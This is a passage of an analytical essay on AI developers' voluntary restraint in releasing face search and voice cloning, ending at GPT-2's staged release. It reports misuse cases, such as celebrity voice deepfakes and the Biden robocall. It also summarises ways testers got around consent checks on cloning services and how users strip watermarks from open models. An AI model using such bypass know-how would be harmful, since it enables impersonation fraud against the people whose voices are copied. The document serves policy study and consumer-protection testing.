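Stated reasons are the weakest of these tests, because companies choose reasons that sound respectable, but they can still show whether a developer recognises a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that norms lead actors to justify what they do. When the United States explained why it had to keep land mines in Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to explain. Similarly, a developer that releases a capability with a long defence of its safeguards is acknowledging that people expected restraint. If later developers release the same capability without a defence, either people no longer expect restraint or the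 first developer's defence is now taken to cover everyone.

The identity of the first developer to release is also ambiguous evidence. A small start-up fits the race account because it has no established business to endanger, and it fits the norm account because it has little standing among its peers. It also fits the unilateralist's curse if a small company with a small safety team makes larger errors. A respected laboratory going first is more informative because it had both a business and a reputation to lose.

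Sanctions best distinguish the explanations when the first developer to release is blamed but its sales grow, or when the public welcomes the release but few people buy the product. In the first case, developers that fear blame should be deterred, but those that fear losing business should not. If a common cause is at work, developers should keep to the dates they had already planned. In the second case, developers that had held back for fear of blame should release, while those that fear losing business should not change their plans.

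## Face search: Google, Facebook, Clearview AI and Meta's glasses

Face search is a good test of these accounts because courts and regulators punished a company that released it, yet the company kept selling it. A face search uses a photograph of a stranger to find other pictures of that person, often on pages that give a name. Google and Facebook each developed face search but did not release it. The start-up Clearview AI then sold face search to American police, and PimEyes offered a version to anyone with a web browser. Nearly seven years after the press exposed Clearview, neither Google nor Facebook's parent company, Meta, offers a general face search, but Meta has built a narrower feature for its smart glasses and come close to launching it.

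### Two companies that held back

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference in 2011 that Google had built a face recognition system and withheld it. As far as he knew, it was the only technology the company had built and then stopped. He was particularly worried that someone would combine it with phone tracking. At another event that spring, he predicted that some other company would release such a system.

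Facebook had a working face recognition tool by early 2017. Kashmir Hill, a reporter at *The New York Times*, later described a demonstration at Facebook's headquarters in which an engineer wore a baseball cap with a phone fixed to the brim. He turned towards a man across the table, and about two seconds later the phone said the man's name. Facebook never offered the tool to the public.

But Facebook was withholding only part of its face recognition capability. It already compared the faces in newly uploaded photos with those of the uploader's friends and suggested whom to tag. In 2013, when Facebook had 1.19 billion monthly users, it turned this on by default for all of them without asking for their consent, according to EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, a privacy group's account of its complaints to regulators. So Facebook would identify a user's friends in photos but not strangers. Its later plans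 for glasses fall at various points between identifying friends and identifying strangers, and whether they count as releasing face search depends on how broadly one defines the term.

### Why Clearview's step was not a technical one

Face search software turns a picture of a face into a faceprint, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. A database stores the faceprints of many pictures and where each picture came from. To run a search, the software makes a faceprint of the new photograph, compares it with the stored ones and returns those within a cut-off distance.

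Searching a large database of faces requires very accurate software, because the average number of false matches grows in proportion to the number of faces searched. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons, a search produces an average of 3 false matches among 3 billion strangers' faces and 30 among 30 billion. Nobody had software good enough for this in the early 2000s. By 2015, researchers at Facebook and Google had published methods that came close to or exceeded human accuracy on standard tests, and a competent outsider could build on them.

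Outsiders lacked a database of named faces, which Facebook already had. Hill, who wrote a book about Clearview, *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), explained in an interview with EFF, a digital-rights group, how the start-up built its own. Venmo, a payments app, used to show live transactions on its homepage, with users' photographs and links to their profiles. Clearview's technical founder, Hoan Ton-That, had a program visit the page every few seconds and copy the photographs and links, which yielded millions of faces. Clearview did much the same on other sites. It had 3 billion faces by January 2020 and 30 billion about four years later.

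Hill had expected to find a technological mastermind who had beaten Google and Facebook. She concluded instead that Clearview had made "more of an ethical breakthrough than a technological breakthrough", meaning that it was willing to do what the large companies had refused to. She is clearly right about the technology, but the difference may not have been entirely ethical. A 2008 Illinois law requires businesses to get a person's consent before taking a faceprint, and Facebook had been fighting a class action under it over photo tagging since 2015. When the engineer put on his cap in 2017, Facebook therefore had reason to withhold the tool even if nobody there had any scruples. Clearview was a start-up with no users to offend and little money to lose in court, so the fact that it went first is only weak evidence of whether the large companies held back out of scruple or self-interest.

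A Russian company released face search before Clearview did. Its product, FindFace, launched in 2016 and let anyone match a photograph to profiles on the social network VKontakte. PimEyes began in Poland in 2017. Clearview limits its search to police, although at first it also gave access to businesses and wealthy individuals. PimEyes is open to the public, and Hill mentions several similar sites, some free and some requiring a subscription. A stalker gains far more from PimEyes than from a police-only product. By the standard of marginal risk, PimEyes is therefore the more important release, although Clearview drew most of the attention.

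### The reaction to Clearview

Hill revealed Clearview's existence in January 2020. Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and Venmo sent it letters demanding that it stop copying their users' pictures and delete those it had. The companies objected that Clearview had broken their terms of service by taking the pictures, but they didn't say that nobody should build a face search. As far as Hill knows, Clearview changed nothing and none of the companies sued.

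After Hill's report, privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia investigated Clearview and found that it had broken the law by adding people to its database without their consent. Italy fined it €20 million in 2022 and the Netherlands €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, which had no offices in either country, denied that either had authority over it. In the United States, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued under the Illinois law, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide, though it kept its police customers. California gives residents a right to have Clearview delete their faces, but Hill found that fewer than a thousand had asked in two years.

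Many cities and counties acted too. EFF's *Resisting the Menace of Face Recognition* (2021) describes a growing number that had banned government use of face recognition. San Francisco did so in May 2019, eight months before Clearview was widely known, so Clearview's exposure cannot have started the movement. Most of these bans covered only government bodies, so companies could still sell face search to everyone else.

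In June 2020 three large companies stopped or limited sales of their existing face recognition products. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon banned police from using its Rekognition software for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition software to American police departments until a national law regulated it.

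In November 2021, Facebook shut down photo tagging, saying it had to find "the right balance" for a technology that raised privacy and legal concerns. It deleted a database that held the faces of a billion people (Pero, 2026, *Meta Thinks It Can Convince You That Smart Glasses Need Facial Recognition*). But it kept the software that had made the faceprints, and a spokesman declined to rule out using face recognition in later products.

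### Whether the breach strengthened the norm

Clearview's breach appeared to strengthen the norm. Within two years after Clearview was exposed, four of the largest technology companies had given up some use of face recognition. None of them had been offering a search of the open web, so they gave up more than Clearview's critics had asked them to.

The dates suggest other causes. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements within three weeks of the police killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis, during nationwide protests, and five months after the Clearview story. Public debate then was mainly about police violence and about software that made more mistakes with darker faces. Unlike Clearview's product, Rekognition and its competitors compare a face with pictures the customer supplies, such as a police force's own mugshots. Clearview may have made the whole field look worse, but the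 companies' decisions about selling software to police can be explained without it.

Facebook's shutdown is more relevant, because it concerned faceprints of the general public. But the Illinois class action over Facebook's photo tagging began long before the Clearview story, and Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million to settle it. That gave the company an obvious reason to remove the feature, regardless of Clearview.

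The evidence that restraint survived is better than the evidence that it grew stronger. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images in 2023, it trained the model to refuse requests to identify people from their faces. OpenAI was not one of the companies that had held back in the 2010s, and several public face search engines already existed, so it could have argued that the harm was already done. By then, regulators had also made releasing such a capability riskier. Hill told EFF that the Clearview case had prompted regulators to warn other AI companies that they were not entitled to take a picture just because it was public.

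The large companies' restraint over face search lasted for years, although a race account would predict that they would follow Clearview, since it kept its customers through all this. They faced little competitive pressure. Clearview's customers were police officers, so Google and Facebook were not losing business to it, and nobody left Facebook over its refusal to identify strangers. Smart glasses may be the first product to create such pressure.

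### NameTag

Meta considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses, which went on sale in 2021, but left it out because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns. This account comes from MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), which summarizes a February 2026 *New York Times* article by Hill and two colleagues. By early 2025 Meta was discussing the idea again. The new feature, which Meta calls NameTag, would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant.

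Hill and her colleagues had seen a May 2025 memo from Reality Labs, the division that makes the glasses. The staff who wrote it acknowledged "safety and privacy risks", according to The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses*. They planned to offer NameTag first to attendees of a conference for the blind and then to everyone. They also thought political turmoil in the United States made it a good time to launch, because the civil society groups they expected to attack Meta "would have their resources focused on other concerns". Meta did not release the feature at the conference that year.

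The article left open whose faces the glasses would identify. Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* quotes the two main options Meta was weighing. One covered people the wearer was already connected to on a Meta platform, and the other added strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. People familiar with the plans said the feature would not look up just anyone. But Instagram has more than three billion monthly users, so the second option would identify a large share of the people a wearer passes in the street, and for many victims it would hardly differ from a general face search.

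Opposition came quickly. In February, EPIC (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, to act. Three senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in March, and a coalition of campaign groups wrote to him in April. Throughout, Meta said publicly that it was still considering its options.

In June, WIRED reported that much of NameTag was already inside the Meta AI app, which owners of the glasses use and which was installed on more than 50 million phones. Meta had added the components as early as January but had not switched them on. The code would turn faces seen by the glasses into faceprints and compare them with a database on the user's phone. If it found no match, it would crop the face, index it and keep it on the phone for later processing. Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, gave no details of the design, on the grounds that "the feature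 does not exist". The company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, dismissed WIRED's article as dishonest.

A day after the report, Meta published a version of the app without the face recognition software. Meta denied that the timing had anything to do with the report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Meta did not immediately answer when WIRED asked whether it had planned the removal beforehand and whether it still intended to pursue NameTag. The removal should be interpreted cautiously, since deleting unused code from an app takes almost no effort and restoring it is nearly as easy.

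Bosworth soon showed that Meta was still considering the plan. In a July interview he described NameTag by name and in some detail. He said it would store encrypted faces on the wearer's own device, with no central database, and would recognise only people the wearer had met. That is much narrower than the option of naming strangers from their Instagram accounts. His description also does not fit easily with WIRED's finding, repeated in AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*, that the app's database was set up to receive updates from Meta. A database stored on a phone could still contain faceprints that Meta supplied.

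The same article reports that parents in Illinois and California filed a proposed class action in September 2026. They accuse Meta of taking children's photographs from Facebook and Instagram for the glasses' face recognition and for training other AI models. Meta says the suit misrepresents its work and has no merit.

Later that month Meta held Connect, its annual product event, where it announced new Ray-Ban glasses with a camera, a virtual-reality headset and a $349 pair of glasses without a camera. TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) describes the new features at length and doesn't mention face recognition as one of them. At the end of October two senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, asked Meta to say before Thanksgiving whether it had done safety testing and a human rights review of its glasses, according to Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns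 About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026).

There is no sign that Meta has launched NameTag. It put dormant code for the feature on millions of phones and later removed most of it, but customers have never been able to use the feature. Meta is therefore not yet a follower, and its actions so far are better evidence about how a company prepares to end its restraint than about what happens afterwards.

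### The case for releasing it

Bosworth's main argument is about blind people, who he says most often ask Meta to tell them who is in the room, meaning people they know. He adds that veterans with brain injuries have asked for something similar because they struggle to remember whom they are talking to and how they know them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). The senators who wrote in March accepted that face recognition may offer real benefits to blind users, according to the announcement from Senator Edward Markey's office (2026).

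It is a strong argument for a limited feature. A sighted person recognises acquaintances across a room without asking their permission, and it seems hard to deny a blind person the same ability just because it takes a machine. Requiring every acquaintance to register would make the feature much less useful. Face search also has uses beyond disability, and Hill mentions people who look up the faces of those they meet on dating sites to check that they are who they claim to be.

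The accessibility argument gives much less support to naming strangers. A blind user who wants to know which friends have arrived does not need the glasses to recognise every public Instagram account. Bosworth also said that he and his interviewer would both use NameTag to remember names at parties, so Meta evidently intends it for a larger market. Pixel Envy calls it cynical to launch such a product as an accessibility feature first, but accepts that it might help people with disabilities.

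How much harm NameTag would do also depends on its scope. In the April letter, published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), the campaign groups warned that abusers could use the glasses to locate and track women, and that immigration agents could use them to identify people in the street. Some border agents had reportedly already worn Meta's glasses on duty. If the glasses recognised only people the wearer had met, they would be of little use to an agent looking for strangers, but they might still help an abuser who had met the victim. EPIC also worried that Meta itself could track people, even if it showed wearers very little. Keeping the faceprints on the phone would address this worry if no data went back to Meta, but the company would not tell WIRED whether any would.

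Consent remains a problem even in Bosworth's version. In his example, the wearer meets someone called David and tells the glasses to remember him, which the wearer can do without David's consent or knowledge. Courts would have to decide whether Meta has collected a faceprint that is stored on the wearer's phone, and in Illinois a great deal of money could depend on the answer.

### What Meta was waiting for

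In its February statement, Meta said that people often showed interest in this type of feature and that "some products already exist in the market". This appeal to precedent would be natural for a company whose threshold for releasing had been met by other companies' releases. In 2024, two Harvard students had also combined Ray-Ban Meta glasses with PimEyes to identify strangers on the Boston subway. Anyone at Meta could reasonably have argued afterwards that its glasses could already be used to name strangers and that holding back protected fewer people than before.

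Meta's own decisions do not follow the number of releases, though.

| Date | Face search available from others | Penalties and criticism | Decision by Facebook or Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | FindFace and the first version of PimEyes | Illinois class action pending | Builds a tool that names people, does not release it |
| 2021 | Clearview (police only), PimEyes | $650 million settlement the year before | Leaves face recognition out of its glasses, ends photo tagging |
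| May 2025 | The same two and several smaller sites | $1.4 billion Texas settlement the year before; Meta expects critics to be busy | Plans to launch NameTag |
| June 2026 | No large company has released one | Letters from senators and campaign groups, WIRED's report | Removes the code |
| September 2026 | No large company has released one | New class action | Announces new glasses without NameTag |

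A change in the number of releases poorly explains why Meta declined to launch in 2021 but planned to in 2025. If Meta counts small companies' releases, it had already seen several by 2021 and still declined. If it counts only releases by companies of its own size, there had been no face search by May 2025, and Meta planned to launch anyway. It could have been waiting for one more small search engine, but nobody has suggested this.

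The 2021 refusal is imperfect evidence of voluntary restraint, because Meta also had technical difficulties at the time. Glasses and phones have improved since then. If hardware was the main obstacle, it may have delayed Meta more than restraint did, and falling costs would be part of the explanation for the later launch plans. But that would not explain why staff planning the launch in 2025 wrote about how busy their critics were.

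The memo is unusually direct evidence that expected sanctions mattered. In it, Meta expected an attack and looked for a moment when it would be weaker. It did not argue that PimEyes had made face search acceptable. In the terms used earlier, the cost of sanctions S was changing with the date and not with k, the number of others who had released. The memo also suggests that Meta thought the norm was still in force, because it would not have needed to plan around disapproval that had ended. Bosworth seems to hold a similar view. *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems* (Pero, 2026) reports that he expects public opinion to settle what privacy people can expect around smart glasses.

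Distracted campaigners may mean less bad press for a company, but they do little to protect it from the law. The two biometric settlements, $650 million in Illinois and $1.4 billion in Texas, total $2.05 billion. That is about $290 for each of the roughly seven million pairs of glasses that Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica sold in 2025, and the newest model with a camera starts at $449. The parents in the September suit are asking for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. If a court found one violation for each of a million Illinois residents, damages would be between $1 billion and $5 billion.

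Meta was planning a launch within a year of the Texas settlement, so the prospect of such penalties evidently did not rule one out. It may have shaped the design, since a feature that keeps faceprints on the user's phone and covers only people the user has met is easier to defend in court than one that draws on Instagram. If so, the fines affected which feature Meta planned to release more than whether it planned to release one. The only public evidence for this is that Bosworth's description in July was narrower than the options reported in February.

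Competition gave Meta a reason to release NameTag. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted it because it would make the glasses stand out, and people who worked on them told Hill and her colleagues that it would distinguish them from glasses OpenAI was developing. A company that wants a feature to set its product apart gains more by releasing it before its rivals than by waiting for them. This pressure has not yet been enough to make Meta release NameTag. Even without it, Meta sells more smart glasses than any other company, and Apple has reportedly delayed its own pair while it works out how to handle privacy.

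## Voice cloning: from Adobe's unreleased demo to products anyone can use

Large companies still withhold a general face search, but several now sell voice cloning, which makes a computer speak any text in a particular person's voice. The start-up ElevenLabs opened a cloning service to the public in January 2023, and people misused it within a week. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each had a comparable system, and ElevenLabs prospered, yet all three announced after its launch that they were holding a system back. This suggests that one release is not enough to end restraint. OpenAI and Microsoft now sell cloning, but they require a recording of the speaker giving consent.

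### How a system copies a voice

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains the method behind its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine. OpenAI trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker is most likely to make for a given text. To copy a new voice, a user supplies 15 seconds of speech and the text to be spoken, without retraining the model. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result closely matches how that speaker would say the text.

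ElevenLabs also sells a slower "professional" clone, for which it does retrain a model, usually over three to six hours, and recommends 30 minutes to three hours of audio. ElevenLabs says its instant clone works from as little as ten seconds, though one to two minutes gives a better copy. Few private people have half an hour of clean speech online, but a holiday video easily contains the ten seconds needed for an instant clone.

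### Who withheld and who released

In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo, an audio editor that let users type words and add them to a recording in the speaker's own voice. It needed about 20 minutes of speech, according to Creative Bloq's *Adobe prototypes 'Photoshop for audio'*. The presenter, Zeyu Jin, said Adobe knew about the legal and ethical problems and was working on watermarks and other protections, according to GXpress' *Now Adobe shows why you can't believe your ears (video)*. Adobe never turned VoCo into a product.

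Adobe didn't describe keeping VoCo unreleased as restraint. *Adobe VoCo* (2016), a thread on the company's user forum, quotes its answer to people who wanted to try the editor: VoCo was "still a research prototype and has not yet been planned for release". The answer doesn't mention danger. Adobe may have been cautious, or it may have had a good demo but no finished product.

The Montreal start-up Lyrebird took the opposite course in 2017, arguing that giving everyone the technology would teach people not to trust recordings. It said it could copy a voice from a minute of audio. Its first public product asked users to read sentences from a screen, so it mostly copied the voices of people who cooperated. Descript, an audio-editing company, bought Lyrebird in 2019.

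In 2018, Google researchers published a method for cloning voices that reused a network trained to tell speakers apart. The network turned a few seconds of speech into a list of numbers describing the voice, and other networks generated speech to match. Google released audio samples but not the software or the trained model. In 2019, Corentin Jemine, a student at the University of Liège in Belgium, rebuilt the system for his master's thesis and put the code and trained models online. The cloned voices sounded rough by later standards, but because Google had published its method, one student was able to undo most of the effect of withholding the model.

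In early January 2023, Microsoft published a paper describing VALL-E, a system that could imitate a voice from only three seconds of speech. Microsoft warned in the paper that people could use it to impersonate a particular speaker or fool voice identification, and did not release it. When VALL-E 2 followed in June 2024, Microsoft called it purely a research project and said it had no plans to put it in a product. Meta withheld the model and code of its own system, Voicebox, in June 2023, citing the risk of misuse.

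ElevenLabs launched a few weeks after the VALL-E paper. According to Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*, a former Google engineer and a former Palantir strategist founded the company, which opened its test version to the public on 23 January 2023 and announced a $2 million investment the same day. If releasing voice cloning means letting anyone make a convincing copy of another person's voice without that person's help, ElevenLabs is the best candidate for the first developer to break with voluntary restraint. Jemine's system could copy voices earlier, but less convincingly and only for people comfortable with code.

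By then OpenAI had Voice Engine, a model it developed in late 2022. In September 2023 it began using the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies, and in November it let developers use six preset voices, each made from a 15-second recording of a professional actor. It first showed the public that the model could copy other people's voices on 29 March 2024, fourteen months after ElevenLabs' launch. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) says the company was being cautious "due to the potential for synthetic voice misuse", and the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year". A small group of partners could use the system if they obtained each speaker's explicit consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial.

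OpenAI also wanted the public to learn what was possible, and it urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. Lyrebird had given much the same reason for releasing its technology as OpenAI gave for previewing Voice Engine but withholding it. OpenAI's warning probably reached more people than a small start-up's would have, and OpenAI could issue it without giving anyone the tool, but by 2024 scammers already had other tools.

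### Misuse and its consequences

On the first weekend after ElevenLabs' launch, users of the web forum 4chan posted clips in which a copy of the actor Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf* and a copy of the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a congresswoman. Vice found that one post with many such clips linked to ElevenLabs' test version. On the Monday, a week after the launch, ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". It said it was considering further safeguards: asking for payment details, checking full identity documents, or reviewing every cloning request by hand.

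By Wednesday the company had decided to stop free users from creating custom voices, ban accounts that people reported for harmful content, and launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). The plan included something like the first of the three safeguards it had considered, which was also the least burdensome. Reviewing requests by hand would have meant that users could no longer clone voices instantly.

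A year later, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received an automated call in which Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the non-profit Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) said that a political consultant and a magician had made the voice with ElevenLabs' software. The security company Pindrop cleaned up a recording of the call, and ElevenLabs' own detector rated that version an 84 per cent match with its technology. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible. Fortune (2024) reported that five of the company's 40 staff were handling content at the time.

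Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024. The commission, which regulates US telephone services, ruled that an old law against artificial voices in such calls covered them. It also fined the consultant $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The penalties fell on the people who made and carried the call, not on ElevenLabs. Investors valued the company at $1.1 billion in the month of the robocall.

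So the first developer to release drew blame while its business grew, which should deter developers afraid of blame but not those afraid of losing business. Two months after the robocall, OpenAI announced that it was withholding Voice Engine and mentioned the election. It may have feared blame, but it may also have sincerely come to expect more harm, since the call had just shown what someone could do with a single account.

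The total harm from cloning is harder to measure. Criminals reportedly used software that imitates voices before ElevenLabs existed. Brookman cites a case reported in 2019 in which a British energy executive wired $240,000 to Hungary, thinking he was talking to his boss. Consumer Reports also collected members' accounts of calls in which a voice like a relative's described a car accident or asked for money. One man who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work was fooled by a voice like his nephew's. But a frightened relative can also mistake a human impostor's voice, so we can't tell from these accounts how many callers used cloning. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to Consumer Federation of America (2026), but that total covers impersonation of every kind.

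### Testing the safeguards

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of voice cloning products from six companies. Researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product, using publicly available recordings. They easily succeeded with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had a legal right to the voice. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name, an email address or both to open an account.

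Descript and Resemble AI did more to check consent. Resemble required the user to record speech live, but the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript, which had bought Lyrebird, required a specific spoken statement of consent, the only check that gave the researchers much difficulty. A scammer could still fake the statement by first cloning the victim's voice on another service. That scammer would then have little need of Descript, so the check may do more to protect Descript's reputation than to protect the victim.

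Consumer Reports chose the six companies because their products were cheap and their practices varied, so the result is not an estimate for the whole market. But it shows that effective checks were possible in a cheap product and that most of the companies had not adopted them. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* argues that products with so few safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Among other measures, Brookman recommends collecting credit card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording, and blocking phrases common in scams.

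ElevenLabs had safeguards that this test did not capture. It blocks some high-risk voices, and Biometric Update reported in March 2025 that such a block covered hundreds of public figures. That might have stopped the Biden call, but it doesn't protect a grandmother from a call in her grandson's cloned voice, because no company could list every private person. ElevenLabs verifies the speaker more carefully for professional clones than for instant ones, but instant clones are good enough for most telephone scams, where the line is bad and the call is short.

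Speechify's safeguards were still weak more than a year later. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, describes tests of Speechify's product. The company now asks the person whose voice is being cloned to read a script, but the testers found that it did not check whether the speaker had read the right words, and that a user could skip the script by uploading a file. They cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the New Hampshire robocall message word for word. Speechify's voices also read out demands for gift cards, unpaid taxes and bail money.

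Anyone with a Speechify account could repeat the tests described in the complaint. The company's cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month and, according to the complaint, is always billed for a full year, or $228. In 2025, scam victims aged 60 and over reported losing an average of more than $38,000. A single scam that took that amount would cover the subscription more than 160 times over, so the price would hardly deter a scammer. A payment record might, if the scammer used a real card.

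### What the companies offer now

In December 2025 OpenAI announced broader access to Custom Voices. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, described them as a way for organisations to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice", and said OpenAI limited them to eligible customers for safety. This restriction still applied in October 2026. Customers must go through OpenAI's sales staff and can make at most 20 voices from recordings. The speaker must read aloud a fixed statement consenting to the copy, and OpenAI rejects statements that depart from the wording and samples in a different voice. Any developer can create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI tells users not to request imitations of named people.

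Microsoft says its cloud service for personal voices also requires speakers to record a statement giving their name and the name of the company that will use the copy. Microsoft sells voice cloning through this service while withholding VALL-E 2, so "withholding" is a poor description of the company as a whole.

| Product | Who can clone a voice | Check on the speaker's consent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Custom Voices | Customers OpenAI considers eligible | Fixed spoken statement; the sample must match the voice |
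| Microsoft, personal voice | Customers of its cloud service | Spoken statement with the speaker's name |
| ElevenLabs, professional clone | Paying users | New recordings compared with the samples |
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | Paying users | User confirms having the right and the consent |
| Speechify Studio | Subscribers, from $19 a month | Script and tick box, with no effective check |
| Open-weight models | Anyone with a suitable computer | None that a user cannot remove |

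Elon Musk's company xAI also lets users clone a voice, using a clip of up to two minutes. In June 2026 it offered this only in the United States, excluding Illinois, according to a copy of its documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Illinois was probably excluded because the state law that cost Facebook $650 million over faceprints also covers voiceprints. If so, a legal penalty for one capability limited the release of another at a different company six years later.

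### Why large companies waited

A developer that considered only marginal risk would have had little reason to withhold Voice Engine in March 2024. A scammer whom OpenAI turned away could go to ElevenLabs, so OpenAI's release would have added harm only if its copies were better, cheaper or easier to get. OpenAI withheld the system anyway, and in June it also restricted GPT-4o, a newer model that generates speech directly, to preset voices. These dated refusals help measure a developer's threshold, meaning the number of rivals that must offer a capability before it does too. OpenAI declined to offer cloning even though others were selling it, so its threshold was higher than the number of rivals it had seen, or it had no threshold.

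A better explanation is probably that companies holding back lost little by waiting. OpenAI could sell most of Voice Engine's value without letting anyone copy a voice, because customers who want a talking assistant are usually happy with a preset one. Facebook was in a similar position when it used face recognition to tag friends but withheld the tool that named strangers. ElevenLabs could not withhold cloning so easily, because it was one of its main products. No internal document confirms this account, but it explains why the start-up released first and why its success put so little pressure on the others.

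Large companies also had more to fear from bad publicity. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a preset ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actor Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said it had hired a different actor and had not meant to imitate Johansson. A service that could copy anyone's voice must have looked even riskier to these companies.

It is less clear what changed by December 2025. The election was over, and OpenAI had added one of the two safeguards it had asked for in March 2024, a check that the speaker knowingly takes part. Its published instructions for custom voices don't mention the other, a list of prominent voices that nobody may copy, though a working consent check makes such a list less necessary. Better safeguards alone can't explain the timing, because spoken consent was not new. Demand from businesses building telephone agents may have mattered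 more. These customers usually hire an actor who willingly reads the consent statement, so OpenAI could serve them without offering what ElevenLabs had offered in 2023. OpenAI has not yet released voice cloning under the definition of release used above.

### Whether consent has become a norm

Nearly every company that sells voice cloning now says that the speaker must agree. Even Speechify advertises its instant cloning with the words "consent required". A company that felt no pressure to ask for consent would have little reason to add a script and then not check it. This is reasonable evidence of a norm about what companies should say, but much weaker evidence of a norm about what they should build. The stricter practice is most visible at OpenAI and Microsoft, which have large existing businesses to protect.

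The norm predates the abuse in 2023, since Lyrebird already had users read sentences from a screen in 2017. The instant cloners dropped that step because it made their products slower and less useful, and some later restored a version that takes the user almost no effort. Few regulators have pushed them to do more. More than 75,000 people signed a petition asking the Federal Trade Commission to hold cloning companies accountable (Consumer Reports, *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*), and the agency was still being urged to act in 2026, in the complaint against Speechify.

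Strict checks that stop scammers from cloning strangers' voices can also exclude some of the people who would benefit most from cloning. During OpenAI's preview, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the sound from a video she had made for a school project. Someone in her position might be unable to read OpenAI's consent statement aloud, and the instructions for ordinary customers describe no alternative. A hospital could vouch for its patients, but that requires staff to review individual cases, which the cheap services avoid.

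Open-weight models limit what any of these checks can achieve. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes that a language model write a new consent sentence for each session and that the system clone the voice from a recording of that sentence, so an old clip of the victim would be useless. But a person running the model on their own computer can delete this step. They can also delete the watermarking step in Chatterbox, a cloning model that Resemble AI published in 2025, because the published code adds the watermark after generating the speech. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepted that open-source cloning complicates matters but told Claburn that companies' safeguards still matter. That seems right for now, since many scammers will use a website rather than install software, but the safeguards will matter less as the software gets easier to install.

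In August 2025, two and a half years after Microsoft withheld VALL-E, its researchers published the weights for VibeVoice, a model that could imitate a voice from a short sample. Early the next month Microsoft disabled the code repository, saying that people had used the model in ways the company did not intend. By then users had made copies, which they kept sharing.

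## GPT-2: a staged release and the people who copied the model

Microsoft lost control of VibeVoice because users copied files it had published. In 2019, outsiders instead rebuilt a language model, GPT-2, that OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February and released only a version less than a tenth of the full size. Two students put their own copy online before OpenAI released the full model in November. OpenAI had announced its plan to release the full model two days before the students published, so their copy did not prompt that plan. OpenAI was also trying to start a norm of restraint in a field where researchers generally expected each other to publish their models.

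### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue an opening sentence for a page or more by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. About half its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset. It knew some researchers could rebuild and publish the model, but hoped to keep their number small while the field discussed what to do.

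OpenAI had other reasons for withholding GPT-2, according to Shevlane's thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that withholding was partly symbolic. Staff wanted the field to get used to caution before it built more dangerous models. In January 2019 they had read a blog post in which Google researchers listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related model. Cameron and others expected Google to treat such systems as ordinary research, and wanted to frame the issue first. The prospect of a rival's release therefore helped prompt OpenAI to announce its restraint.

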